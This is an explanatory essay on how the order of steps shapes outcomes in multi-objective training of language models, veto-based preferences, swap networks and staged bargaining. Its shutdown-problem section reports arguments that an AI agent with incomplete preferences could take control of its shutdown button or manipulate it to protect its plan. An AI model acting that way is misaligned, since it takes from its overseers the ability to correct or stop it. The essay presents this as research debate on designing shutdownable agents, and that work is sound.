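The version with p = 1 rescales the two gradients to the same length, so the shortest vector always gives them equal weights. But the update formula in the paper's appendix applies those weights to the original losses, not to the rescaled gradients. Read literally, the formula describes ordinary training on an equally weighted average of the losses, which doesn't guarantee that both objectives gain.

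### PAMA: unanimity about responses

Comparing full gradients takes a lot of computation in a model with billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this by using advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than expected on each objective. Its method, PAMA, replaces negative advantages with zero and then finds the weighted average closest to zero. Because none of the numbers are now negative, that average is the smallest of them. If a response has advantages of 3 and 1, the model learns from it with strength 1. If the advantages are 3 and −2, the strength is zero.

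In effect, PAMA trains the model only on responses that beat expectations on every objective. This does not ensure that every objective gains from the update, because making some responses more likely makes others less likely. The convergence proof is also weaker than it looks, because it treats the model's output as a single probability and leaves out the average over responses. It also counts a combined advantage of zero as a stationary point, even when the method got that zero by replacing a negative advantage.

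He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, a cheaper approximation of MGDA. They first used each method to train GPT-2, a small model with 125 million parameters, to write film reviews that were both positive and long. PAMA scored highest on both objectives in testing, with 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length. The weighted sum scored 1.62 and 1.23, and MGDA-UB scored 1.47 and 1.19.

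The picture was different for LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters that they trained to give harmless and long answers.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length score | Approximate characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | −0.28 | 9.08 | 1,270 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 | 750 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 | 440 |

He and Maghsudi conclude that PAMA optimizes both objectives effectively, but its answers were the shortest of the three methods. No method here beats another on both scores, so whether PAMA's result is the best balance depends on how much length matters. The tables also omit the starting model, so we can't tell from them whether both objectives improved.

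The scale of the rewards probably affected where PAMA ended up. Multiplying the length reward by ten makes its advantages ten times larger, so harmlessness more often has the smaller advantage. The smaller advantage sets the strength of the update, much as in steepest common ascent. In the table, the length score varies by about 6 points and harmlessness by less than 1, which may be why PAMA favored harmlessness.

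In a further test, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) was trained to give funny and long answers. Under MGDA-UB, both scores fell during training, which a common-ascent method should prevent. However, the version of MGDA-UB used by He and Maghsudi also computes its weights from advantages rather than gradients, so this failure is weak evidence about exact common ascent.

### RACO: letting the user choose

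A user who knows what balance they want can set the objectives' weights directly. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a method called RACO. It needs no reward models and learns directly from pairs of responses in which people, or a simple rule, preferred one to the other. RACO starts from the average of the objectives' gradients, using the user's weights. It then adds a limited correction, as CAGrad does, but caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user gave it.

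Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and short enough steps, RACO can converge only to stationary points of the user's weighted average. The user's weights then serve as implied weights at the stopping point. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75 in the two-point example, RACO would end at (0.5, 0) from any start. If it started at the peak of u1, u1 would fall, so the method no longer guarantees that every utility gains.

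A small numerical example in the paper shows the drawback, using two directly opposed objectives with weights of 0.05 and 0.95, where lower losses are better.

| | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| CAGrad, after 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| RACO, after 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 |
| CAGrad, after 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| RACO, after 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 |

CAGrad's first step improves both objectives. The cap makes RACO's first step worse for objective 1 and better for objective 2, in line with the weights.

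In the main experiments, RACO often improved both objectives anyway. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write good, short summaries of Reddit posts. In 60 per cent of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was longer. The baselines were a plain weighted loss and AMoPO, another method that takes weights from the user. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's preference for good summaries, but only RACO also improved its preference for short ones. Across five settings of the weights, RACO had the best trade-off curve on both models.

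They also trained Qwen and Gemma models for helpfulness and harmlessness and asked GPT-5.1 to compare the answers with those of the two baselines. RACO won 53 to 77 per cent of the comparisons with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and 47 to 71 per cent with equal weights, depending on the model and the baseline. The experimenters told GPT-5.1 to put harmlessness first, so these figures measure balance by a standard they chose.

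The outcome depended on the size of the correction as well as the user's weights. Chen and colleagues tuned that size for each group of models, from 0.4 to 0.8 of the length of the weighted gradient. In one test, a larger correction gave slightly better but longer summaries. They acknowledge that their proof assumes exact gradients, while the training uses batches. A proof for batches would have to show how noise affects the cap.

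### How much the end points vary

The clearest test of path dependence would repeat the same training from different starting models and measure how far apart the runs end. The papers discussed here contain little evidence of this kind.

*PSMGD* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2024) tests each method on a toy problem with ten runs from random starting points. The two objectives depend only on the distances to two peaks that are 2 units apart, so the Pareto set is the same segment as in the two-point example. Both MGDA and the paper's own method, which recomputes the weights only every few steps, ended at different points of the segment in different runs. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage because it reveals a range of trade-offs. But for a designer who runs the training once, the trade-off the model gets may depend on chance. The paper shows the spread only in a plot and doesn't quantify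 it.

They also found that the weights stopped changing within five steps, so in this problem the starting point largely determines the weights for the whole run.

Some papers repeat runs without deliberately varying the starting point. Huang and Chen trained image classifiers on four kinds of pictures and report standard deviations for the accuracies. These ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points for SMG and from 2.0 to 3.8 for a fixed weighted sum, so common ascent gave more consistent results in that test. He and Maghsudi ran GPT-2 with eight random seeds, but started every run from the same model. They used only one seed for each of the larger models. Li and colleagues report one result per method and note that a model with different initial abilities might end with a different balance.

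Chen and colleagues trained two versions of the same Qwen model, one already tuned to follow instructions and one not. But they also changed the size of the correction from 0.4 to 0.8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

In language model training, the starting model usually appears in the objectives too. GAPO and PAMA penalize the trained model for moving away from it, and RACO measures each preference relative to it. Replacing the starting model therefore also changes the candidate utilities. An experiment to isolate the effect of the starting point would keep the same reference model in the objectives and change only the initial parameters.

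## How the order of offers decides the outcome among separate options

An optimizer can be path dependent even without gradients or noise. Many choices, such as job offers or pizza toppings, are between separate options, so there is no slope to follow. The optimizer considers one offer at a time under the weak form of the unanimity rule, so in effect any one candidate utility can block an offer. No step rule picks the next move, so the outcome depends on which offer comes first.

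### Two friends and a pizza

The following example is adapted from a 2023 essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment. Ana and Ben share a pizza and score the toppings like this:

| Topping | Ana (u1) | Ben (u2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

Ana and Ben start with plain cheese. If the shop offers anchovy first, both of them gain, so they accept. Ben then vetoes pepperoni, which would lower his score from 3 to 2, and they stay at anchovy. If the shop offers pepperoni first, they accept it. Ana then vetoes anchovy, and they stay at pepperoni.

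If the shop offers mushroom first, Ana and Ben take it, Ana vetoes anchovy, and both accept pepperoni when it is offered. So if the shop offers each of the three toppings once, two of the six possible orders end at anchovy and four at pepperoni. Without mushroom, one of the two possible orders ends at anchovy and the other at pepperoni. Ana and Ben never end with mushroom, since both prefer pepperoni, but adding mushroom raises the chance of pepperoni from a half to two thirds when the order is random.

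Whoever sets the order can therefore choose between anchovy and pepperoni without lying or hiding an option. For example, a friend of Ben's behind the counter could get him anchovy by offering it first. If the shop offers both toppings at once, the vetoes don't decide between them, because Ana and Ben both prefer either topping to plain cheese. They would need some other way to decide, such as a coin toss.

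### Why nobody can exploit the pair

Decision theorists often defend complete preferences with the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the victim, that leads back to the starting position with less money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will keep paying a little to swap C for B, B for A and A for C.

Wentworth argued in 2019 that a committee whose members all have vetoes can't be led through a series of trades that leaves it with the same option and less money, even though its preferences are incomplete. Each trade that Ana and Ben accept, with any fee included, raises at least one score and lowers neither. Their total score therefore rises with every trade, so they can't end up with the same topping and less money.

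The pair won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy, but this is a preferential gap, not indifference. If they hold the anchovy pizza and the shop offers pepperoni with garlic bread worth an extra 0.5 to each of them, Ben still vetoes the swap, because the new offer is worth 2.5 to him and the anchovy pizza is worth 3.

Conversely, for any finite list of options, a veto committee can reproduce any transitive preferences that have gaps but no cycles. The committee has one member for each complete ranking that agrees with the preferences. If the preferences put X above Y, every member ranks X higher. If there is a gap between X and Y, some member ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher, so the committee refuses to swap in either direction. A smaller committee often works too. Mathematicians call the smallest possible number of members the order dimension, which is two for the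 pizza menu.

Wentworth's main real-world example was a market. Whether a market accepts a trade depends on who owns what, because each trader decides individually. Two markets with the same total stock of goods can therefore respond differently to the same offer, and past trades affect the response. The market has no utility function over total stocks, but nobody can pump money out of it. Wentworth concluded that a committee is often a better model than a single utility function for systems that competition has made hard to exploit.

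### A route that the vetoes block

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes avoiding money pumps as a less demanding goal than avoiding dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy does at least as well whatever happens and better in at least one case. In their 2023 essay, Wentworth and Lorell reversed the earlier conclusion by showing that a veto committee can follow a dominated strategy.

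Suppose Ana and Ben have a mushroom pizza, and the shop will swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, but not mushroom directly for pepperoni. Ana vetoes the first swap, which would lower her score from 2 to 1. Ben would veto the second, which would lower his from 3 to 2. They keep the mushroom pizza although both would rather have pepperoni. (Moves that are too coarse can stop an optimizer early in a continuous space for a similar reason.) If they know both offers are coming, they can agree beforehand to accept both.

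A contract can help even if the shop will make only one of the offers. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the shop gives them mushroom and then offers anchovy, and a 50 per cent chance that it gives them anchovy and then offers pepperoni. Before they know which will happen, they can agree to waive both vetoes.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Ana's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
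| Vetoes kept | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2 |
| Vetoes waived | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |

Anchovy is as likely as before. The contract only replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

If the two cases are not equally likely, the contract has to include a lottery. Suppose they start with mushroom 75 per cent of the time. Waiving both vetoes would make anchovy more common and lower Ana's average from 1.75 to 1.5. They can instead agree to accept anchovy in place of mushroom a third of the time, and pepperoni in place of anchovy every time. The final chances are 50 per cent for mushroom and 25 per cent for each of the others, and both averages rise by 0.25.

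In general, let a be the overall chance that the contract moves them from mushroom to anchovy, and b the chance that it moves them from anchovy to pepperoni. If a and b are equal, each person's expected gain is

a × (score for pepperoni − score for mushroom).

The score for anchovy cancels out. The gain is positive for both people whatever units they use, so this contract needs no exchange rate between their utilities.

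With the scores in the table, Ana's expected gain is 2b − a and Ben's is 2a − b, so both gain whenever b is between half of a and twice a, even if a and b aren't equal. Contracts in this range divide the gain differently, which gives Ana and Ben something to bargain over.

Wentworth (2023) summarizes the lesson in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* as "Incomplete Preferences Want To Complete". After Ana and Ben waive both vetoes, they accept trades from mushroom to anchovy and from anchovy to pepperoni. A single agent maximizing a weighted average of their scores would accept the same trades, for any weight on Ana's score between one third and two thirds.

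### What the contract assumes

The contract has to be binding, because one party will lose when it is carried out and would then want to veto it. In the 50–50 case, Ana drops from 2 to 1 half the time, and Ben drops from 3 to 2 the other half. If Ana and Ben are candidate utilities inside one program, the contract is easy to enforce, but one of them still loses. The unanimity rule guaranteed that no candidate would end below its starting value. The contract guarantees this only on average, which a designer who chose unanimity out of caution may not accept.

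Ana and Ben also need to sign before they know which pizza they will get. Once they have mushroom and expect only the anchovy offer, Ana has no reason to agree. Their estimate of the odds must also be roughly right. If they waive both vetoes because they expect a 50–50 split and the true split is 75–25, Ana's average falls by 0.25 while Ben's rises by 1.25.

Finally, a contract can benefit both people only if the menu has the right pattern. Here, anchovy has a gap with mushroom and with pepperoni, and both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If the menu had only anchovy and pepperoni, any change in the odds would help one person and hurt the other, so no contract could benefit both and they would have no reason to close the gap.

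### Comparing plans instead of offers

The dispute over incomplete preferences matters to these researchers because of the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a useful AI agent that neither prevents nor causes the pressing of its shutdown button. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. They could still prefer some outcomes to others when the shutdown time is the same. Thornley argues that such agents would not give anything up to influence the button.

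The randomized contract could undermine this proposal. In Wentworth's version, mushroom stands for a worse outcome with the button unpressed, pepperoni for a better outcome with the button unpressed, and anchovy for an outcome with the button pressed. The agent could take control of the button away from people by arranging for it to be pressed in some cases and preventing it in others. This would keep the overall chance of a press the same but improve the outcomes without one.

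Thornley replies that the argument defeats only a myopic veto rule, under which an agent compares each offer with what it has now and ignores later offers. Thornley also defines a lack of preference differently. Wentworth's agent keeps the option it has, while Thornley's sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can compare whole plans instead. On the blocked route from mushroom, it can plan to keep mushroom, stop at anchovy, or continue to pepperoni. Pepperoni is better than mushroom on both scores, so the agent rejects keeping mushroom. Neither anchovy nor pepperoni is better than the other on both scores, so the agent may follow either of the remaining plans.

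Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalizes this idea as a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent rejects any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that was worse than one available earlier.

The second condition is needed when a choice comes in stages. Suppose the shop offers pepperoni now, or a choice between anchovy and mushroom later. The agent may wait, since it has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy. The agent also has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, so if it ignored the past, it might take mushroom after turning down pepperoni. Petersen's rule excludes mushroom because pepperoni was available earlier.

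Petersen proves that an agent using the rule never follows a plan that is worse than another available one. This holds even if the agent's preferences are incomplete or intransitive, provided no cycle contains a strict preference. The result also covers uncertain outcomes, but for an agent that replans at every step, the proof then assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption for an agent that works backwards from its final choices.

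### Do the gaps survive?

In the example with staged offers, the agent reliably takes anchovy over mushroom, as if it preferred anchovy. Petersen calls this kind of effect trammelling. If trammelling spread to every gap in the agent's preferences, the agent would behave as though those preferences were complete.

Petersen argues that this doesn't happen for an agent that knows which choices may lie ahead, because both anchovy and pepperoni were acceptable at the start and the agent followed one of them. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay.

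Petersen proves two results, for cases without chance events, about an agent that meets choices it had not imagined. If the new choices bring no new options, there is no trammelling. If they do bring new options and the agent's preferences are transitive, it can still choose any of the options that it cannot rank against each other, as long as it prefers no other option to any of them. Anchovy and pepperoni meet this condition.

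Another theorem gives a minimum number of options among which the choice stays open. It assumes that the options fall into separate groups, with every pair comparable within a group and no pair comparable across groups. Mushroom and pepperoni would form one group and anchovy another. Adding plain cheese violates this assumption, because it is worse than every other topping and so comparable with all of them. The theorem has limited use for the unanimity rule, because many lists scored by several candidate utilities include an option that every candidate ranks low.

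In the discussion under Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that the rule merely moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan arbitrarily and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Whether a shutdown button works depends on what the agent does, and an agent that has settled on a plan might manipulate the button to protect it. Petersen replies that further conditions in Thornley's proposal are meant to prevent this, but acknowledges that he has not yet formally described an agent that satisfies all of them. Thornley also accepts that such agents act to some extent as if they were filling the gaps in their preferences, and that with varied enough choices they would eventually behave like agents with complete preferences. He leaves open how much of a problem this is.

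The two sides' results are compatible. Wentworth and Lorell show that vetoes applied to one offer at a time can block gains that everybody wants. They also show that parties who can foresee the offers and bind themselves have a reason to give up those vetoes. This doesn't show that every capable agent must have complete preferences, and Petersen's rule is a counterexample to the claim that only agents with complete preferences avoid dominated plans. Petersen's theorems don't establish that an agent would leave a shutdown button alone.

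Petersen's rule also lacks the protection that unanimity provides. Starting from mushroom, it allows the plan that stops at anchovy, which lowers Ana's score from 2 to 1. A designer could prevent such losses by requiring that no candidate's score be lower at the end of a plan than at the start. Only the plan that continues to pepperoni would then pass. The requirement wouldn't apply partway through a plan, so if the shop closed after the first swap, Ana would be left with anchovy. The outcome would also still depend on the order of offers, since plans to go from plain cheese to either anchovy or pepperoni would pass.

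### How hard it is to find a route

Ana and Ben have to find plans before they can compare them. With a few toppings, they can check every route, but the number of routes grows very quickly with the number of people and options.

Consider three people who live in a row, Dana, Eli and Fay. Each owns one object, and only neighbors can swap.

| Person | Owns | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|---|
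| Dana | Apple | Candle, book, apple |
| Eli | Book | Apple, candle, book |
| Fay | Candle | Book, candle, apple |

If Dana and Eli swap first, Dana gets the book and Eli gets the apple. Eli now has his favorite and refuses further swaps. Dana and Fay would both gain by exchanging the book and the candle, but they aren't neighbors, so trading stops. If Eli and Fay swap first, Eli gets the candle and Fay gets the book. Dana and Eli then swap the apple and the candle, and everyone has their favorite. Every swap benefits both people involved, but only the second sequence ends at a Pareto-efficient allocation.

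*Reachable Globally Pareto-Efficient Allocations on Trees Are NP-Complete* (August 2026) proves that, for people connected in a tree, deciding whether any series of mutually beneficial swaps leads to a Pareto-efficient allocation is NP-complete. A tree is a network with exactly one path between any two people, and the three neighbors in a row are a simple case.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A series of swaps is quick to check because, with n people and strict preferences, nobody can trade up more than n − 1 times, which limits the length of the series. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because a fast method for solving it, which nobody has found, would yield a fast method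 for all of them.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a particular object can reach a particular person who wants it most, which is already known to be hard. It adds people to the tree so that the allocation stays inefficient until the object arrives, and any series of swaps that delivers the object can be extended to an efficient allocation. This only doubles the number of people, so a fast test for efficient allocations would also solve the original problem quickly.

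By contrast, a computer can quickly check whether swaps along a tree can reach a given complete allocation. An optimizer could therefore check one proposed allocation even when there are too many possible allocations to search through. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and many actual networks may be easier.

The difficulty depends partly on what counts as efficient. If Eli had liked the book best from the beginning, nobody could have swapped. The starting allocation would then have been the best one reachable, even if Dana and Fay both wanted to trade. In earlier work on swaps in networks, an allocation only had to be one that no other reachable allocation improves on. At least one of these always exists, but Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2021) described it as an open question whether a fast method could find one on every tree. The 2026 theorem concerns a stricter standard, under which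 no allocation can improve on the chosen one, including those that swaps can't reach.

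## Why gains taken in stages depend on how utilities are compared

Ana and Ben had to accept or refuse whole toppings, but the end point can also depend on the sequence when gains are divisible and each stage uses up everything on offer. If part of the possible gain is available now and the rest later, a rule for dividing gains may give one result when the parties divide everything at the end and another when they divide the first part now. In the 1970s economists worked out which rules give the same result either way. Those rules require comparing a unit of one utility with a unit of another.

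### The bargaining problem

John Nash's 1950 model describes a negotiation by a set of attainable utility pairs and a disagreement point, the pair that results if the parties fail to agree. For an optimizer under the unanimity rule, the disagreement point is the starting point, because a veto leaves the optimizer there. A solution is a rule that picks one attainable pair for every such problem. Because the model contains only utilities, two physically different negotiations with the same set and the same disagreement point must have the same solution, as *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) points out.

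The model usually assumes that the set is closed and bounded and contains a pair that both parties prefer to the start. It also assumes free disposal, which means that if a pair is attainable, so is any lower pair that is at least as good as the start for both.

Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two gains, and the utilitarian solution maximizes their sum. The egalitarian solution gives both parties the largest equal gain the set allows. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the start.

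### One stage or two

Let the start be (0, 0), and let the final set contain all non-negative pairs (u1, u2) with u1 + u2 ≤ 2. In a first stage, only the non-negative pairs with 2u1 + u2 ≤ 2 are available. All of these are also in the final set, so the first stage doesn't change which pairs are available in the end.

In a single stage, the product of gains is largest at (1, 1). With two stages, the product in the first is largest at (0.5, 1), because a unit of u1 uses up twice as much of the limit as a unit of u2. The second stage divides the remaining 0.5 equally and ends at (0.75, 1.25). Candidate u2 ends 0.5 ahead of u1 only because of the gains available in the first stage.

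Equal gains lead to (0.67, 0.67) in the first stage and (1, 1) in the second, the same as in a single stage. But the solution depends on units, as the last column shows.

| Rule | One stage | Two stages | One stage, u2 tripled (in original units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of gains | (1, 1) | (0.75, 1.25) | (1, 1) |
| Equal gains | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same results here as the product. Each rule in the table therefore has only one of the two kinds of stability.

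### Kalai's theorem

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, introduced the requirement that the division into stages should not matter. Write F(S, d) for the solution when the attainable set is S and the start is d. If S lies inside a larger set T, the condition is

F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d)),

provided the first-stage result leaves room for both parties to gain in T. The left side is the result of negotiating once, and the right side is the result of settling S first and then continuing from there. The condition has to hold for every possible first stage.

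The theorem combines this condition with three milder ones:

- Everybody ends strictly above the start.
- Multiplying all the utilities by the same number multiplies the outcome by that number.
- Only gains over the start count. Adding a constant to a utility changes no gain, and pairs below the start for either party are irrelevant.

Kalai built the third condition into his model by setting the starting point at zero. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, calls the first condition strong individual rationality and the second homogeneity.

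Only proportional solutions meet all these conditions. A proportional solution raises the utilities in a ratio fixed in advance, such as 3:1, until the set allows no more. A 1:1 ratio gives equal gains.

The conditions already imply that the solution leaves no room in S for both to gain. If it did, we could negotiate S a second time, starting from the first result. The second stage would add a strict gain for both, so negotiating S twice would give a different result from negotiating it once, which the conditions rule out.

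The rest of the proof is short if we use triangles, as Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, does in a longer proof of a related theorem:

1. Let p = (p1, p2) be the solution for the triangle u1 + u2 ≤ 1, starting from (0, 0). Then p1 + p2 = 1, and the solution for the larger triangle u1 + u2 ≤ R is R times p.
2. Take any other set S with the same start, and call its solution x = (x1, x2). Choose R large enough for the triangle to contain S and leave room beyond x.
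3. Settle S first. The part of the triangle above x is another triangle, of size R − x1 − x2, so the second stage ends at x + (R − x1 − x2)p.
4. This must equal Rp, the result of a single stage. Cancelling Rp leaves x = (x1 + x2)p.

So x1 and x2 are in the ratio p1 to p2, whatever the shape of S. For the product rule, p = (0.5, 0.5), which would require x1 = x2, but the rule gives (0.5, 1) in the first stage of the example.

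The requirement of strict gains is essential because the staging condition alone allows a rule that never leaves the start, as Rachmilevitch notes, and also a rule that gives every gain to u1.

### The rate of exchange

A fixed ratio of gains has meaning only once the units of each utility are fixed. Tripling u2 changes what "one unit of u1 for each unit of u2" requires, which is why the equal-gains solution moved from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5). Replacing the ratio 1:1 with 1:3 would undo the change, but we would have to know that the new units are a third the size of the old ones. A proportional solution therefore requires a rate of exchange between the utilities, which the staging condition does not supply.

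Scale invariance (the requirement that units should not matter) conflicts with more than staging. If the second stage leaves nobody worse off, a rule that satisfies Kalai's condition never gives anybody less when the set of options grows. Kıbrıs and Tapkı (2010), in *Bargaining with Nonanonymous Disagreement*, describe this property, strong monotonicity, as incompatible with scale invariance in Nash's model. The exceptions are rules that leave somebody with no gain. For example, a dictatorial rule, which gives one party everything, has both properties.

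The rate of exchange between utilities can vary. In *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (1977), Myerson used a condition on sequences of problems and allowed the scales to be stretched. He found that the solution must equalize gains in some ordinal scales, which keep each party's ranking but not necessarily the size of its differences. Someone still has to choose those scales. When all utilities are positive, one example is equal percentage gains, which compound in the same way however many stages there are.

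Proportional solutions can also leave gains unused. Suppose u1 can rise to at most 1 and u2 to at most 2, independently of each other. Equal gains stop at (1, 1), although u2 could double without any loss to u1. Letting u2 take the remainder, to end at (1, 2), uses all the gains but makes the result depend on the stages again. If the next stage allows every pair with u1 + u2 ≤ 4, this modified rule moves from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2.5), whereas in a single stage it would have ended at (2, 2).

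### Weaker conditions on staging

An optimizer may want to secure some gains before anyone knows which moves will be available later. Rachmilevitch (2012) formalizes this as a condition called interim improvement. The set of available utility pairs will eventually be either S or a larger set T. The condition requires a pair, better than the start for everyone, that the parties can adopt in the meantime without changing the final outcome in either case.

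The equal-gains rule meets this condition in the example. The parties can adopt (0.3, 0.3) and still end at (0.67, 0.67) in the smaller set or (1, 1) in the larger one. The product rule does not meet it. Its outcome stays at (1, 1) in the larger set only if the interim pair has u1 = u2, and at (0.5, 1) in the smaller set only if u2 = 2u1. Only the starting point, (0, 0), satisfies both. Rachmilevitch proves that the proportional solutions are again the only ones that satisfy interim improvement, continuity and two mild axioms.

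The utilitarian solution fails Kalai's condition for a different reason, which is that someone may gain in the first stage and then have to lose that gain for the total to reach its maximum. If the final set is u1 + 2u2 ≤ 4, the total is highest at (4, 0). If the first stage allows only 2u1 + u2 ≤ 1, the total there is highest at (0, 1). Neither utility may fall in the second stage, so the process ends at (2, 1), with a total of 3 instead of 4.

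A weaker condition requires the two procedures to agree only when the first-stage result gives nobody more than the single-stage outcome does. The utilitarian solution meets this condition because the single-stage outcome is still available in the second stage and still has the highest total. The product rule still fails, because the first-stage result (0.5, 1) gives nobody more than the single-stage outcome (1, 1), yet the second stage ends at (0.75, 1.25).

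In *Step-by-Step Negotiations and Utilitarianism*, Rachmilevitch (2021) weakens Kalai's condition to monotone step-by-step negotiations. Only the individually rational utilitarian solution satisfies this weaker condition along with several classical axioms. That solution picks the outcome with the highest total utility among those that leave nobody below their starting point. One of the axioms, conflict freeness, requires a Pareto-optimal result whenever all parties can have their maximum at once. The equal-gains solution violates it by stopping at (1, 1) even when (1, 2) would give both parties their maximum. If weak Pareto optimality replaces conflict freeness, the utilitarian and equal-gains solutions are the only two that satisfy all the conditions.

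The weaker condition allows more solutions, but the utilities still need common units, because a total depends on those units as much as equal gains do. Rachmilevitch also shows that the monotone condition can replace the original one in Kalai's theorem if the solution varies continuously with the attainable set.

### When the sequence is known

Without common units, a rule has very little information for choosing an outcome in a single bargaining problem with two parties. In the earlier set u1 + u2 ≤ 2, replacing u1 by u1²/2 and u2 by 2 − (2 − u2)²/2 preserves every ranking and maps the set and its start onto themselves. A rule that uses only rankings must therefore pick a pair that this replacement leaves unchanged. But (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1.5), and the only unchanged pairs on the frontier are its two ends, (2, 0) and (0, 2).

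Shapley (1969), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, showed by a simple argument that a bargaining theory with certain minimal properties cannot rely on purely ordinal utilities. According to Kıbrıs, the only two-party solutions that survive are the dictatorial ones and the one that never leaves the start. (Other ordinal solutions exist for three or more parties.)

In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) avoid this obstacle by adding information to the problem. They take as given a sequence of expanding sets of attainable utilities, which they call an agenda. For example, a union and an employer might settle pay first, then hours, then pensions, with each new issue enlarging the set. The solution is a path with one agreement for each moment.

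The agenda is a smooth function f of the utilities that rises when either utility rises. The pairs available at time t are those with f(u1, u2) ≤ t. Let f1 and f2 be the rates at which f increases with u1 and u2. Then f1 is the time the frontier takes to advance by one unit of u1 with u2 held fixed.

Suppose the parties are on the frontier at time t, and the frontier then moves on by a short time Δt. To first order, the gains Δu1 and Δu2 that take them to the new frontier satisfy

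f1Δu1 + f2Δu2 = Δt.

Now apply Nash's rule to this small problem and maximize Δu1 × Δu2. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so f1Δu1 and f2Δu2 must each be Δt/2. With n parties, each term is Δt/n. Dividing by Δt and letting it shrink to zero gives the differential equation

dui/dt = 1/(n fi), for every party i.

O'Neill and colleagues call the path that follows this equation the ordinal solution. At every moment, the ratio of the two parties' gains equals the rate at which the current frontier allows them to trade one utility for the other. This rate can change as the frontier moves.

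The path doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each utility. If v = h(u2) replaces u2, where h is any smooth increasing function with a positive slope, then f rises with v at the rate f2/h′. The equation then gives v a gain of h′/(n f2), which is h′ times the old gain in u2, so the path goes through the same physical agreements. The path depends on the order of the agenda but not on its speed.

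The derivation also works with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in place of Nash's. A smooth frontier is nearly straight over a short advance, and the two solutions agree when the frontier is straight. O'Neill and colleagues prove that both lead to the same path in the limit.

They also derive the ordinal solution from five axioms: efficiency at every moment, symmetry, invariance to linear changes of units, a form of continuity, and time consistency. Invariance to all other increasing transformations follows, because a smooth transformation is almost linear over a short distance.

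Time consistency explains why there is no contradiction with Kalai's theorem. It requires the parties to stay on the same path if they stop at an agreement along it and restart from there. It covers only the stages of the given agenda, whereas Kalai's condition covers every possible first stage.

### How much the agenda decides

The final set in the example was u1 + u2 ≤ 2. Different agendas that lead to this set give different ordinal solutions.

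| Agenda | End point |
|---|---|
| u1 + u2 ≤ t, with t rising from 0 to 2 | (1, 1) |
| 2u1 + u2 ≤ t, with t rising from 0 to 2, then a turn | (0.71, 1.29) |
| u1 + 2u2 ≤ t, with t rising from 0 to 2, then a turn | (1.29, 0.71) |
| 100u1 + u2 ≤ t, with t rising from 0 to 2, then a turn | (0.10, 1.90) |

In the second row, the parties first reach (0.5, 1). The frontier then turns about the point (0, 2) through the lines au1 + u2 = 2, as a falls from 2 to 1. The equation requires u2 to gain a times as much as u1 at each moment, which keeps u1(2 − u2) constant at 0.5. On the final frontier, 2 − u2 equals u1, so u1 is the square root of 0.5. (Strictly, frontiers in an agenda may not touch, but the path stays well away from the point where these do.)

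The last row shows how strong the effect can be. Whoever sets the agenda can bring the end point as close as they like to (0, 2) by at first counting each unit of u1 as worth many units of u2. Every party still gains throughout, and no party can object to the units.

Parties who understand this will disagree about the agenda. In *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*, Hu and Rocheteau (2020) study a buyer with limited cash and a seller who bargain over a divisible good by alternating offers. The buyer and seller can negotiate the whole quantity at once or in equal slices, one after another. As the risk that talks break down goes to zero, negotiating the whole quantity at once gives the Nash outcome. Infinitely many slices give the proportional outcome, with gains measured in money, which is also the ordinal solution for that agenda.

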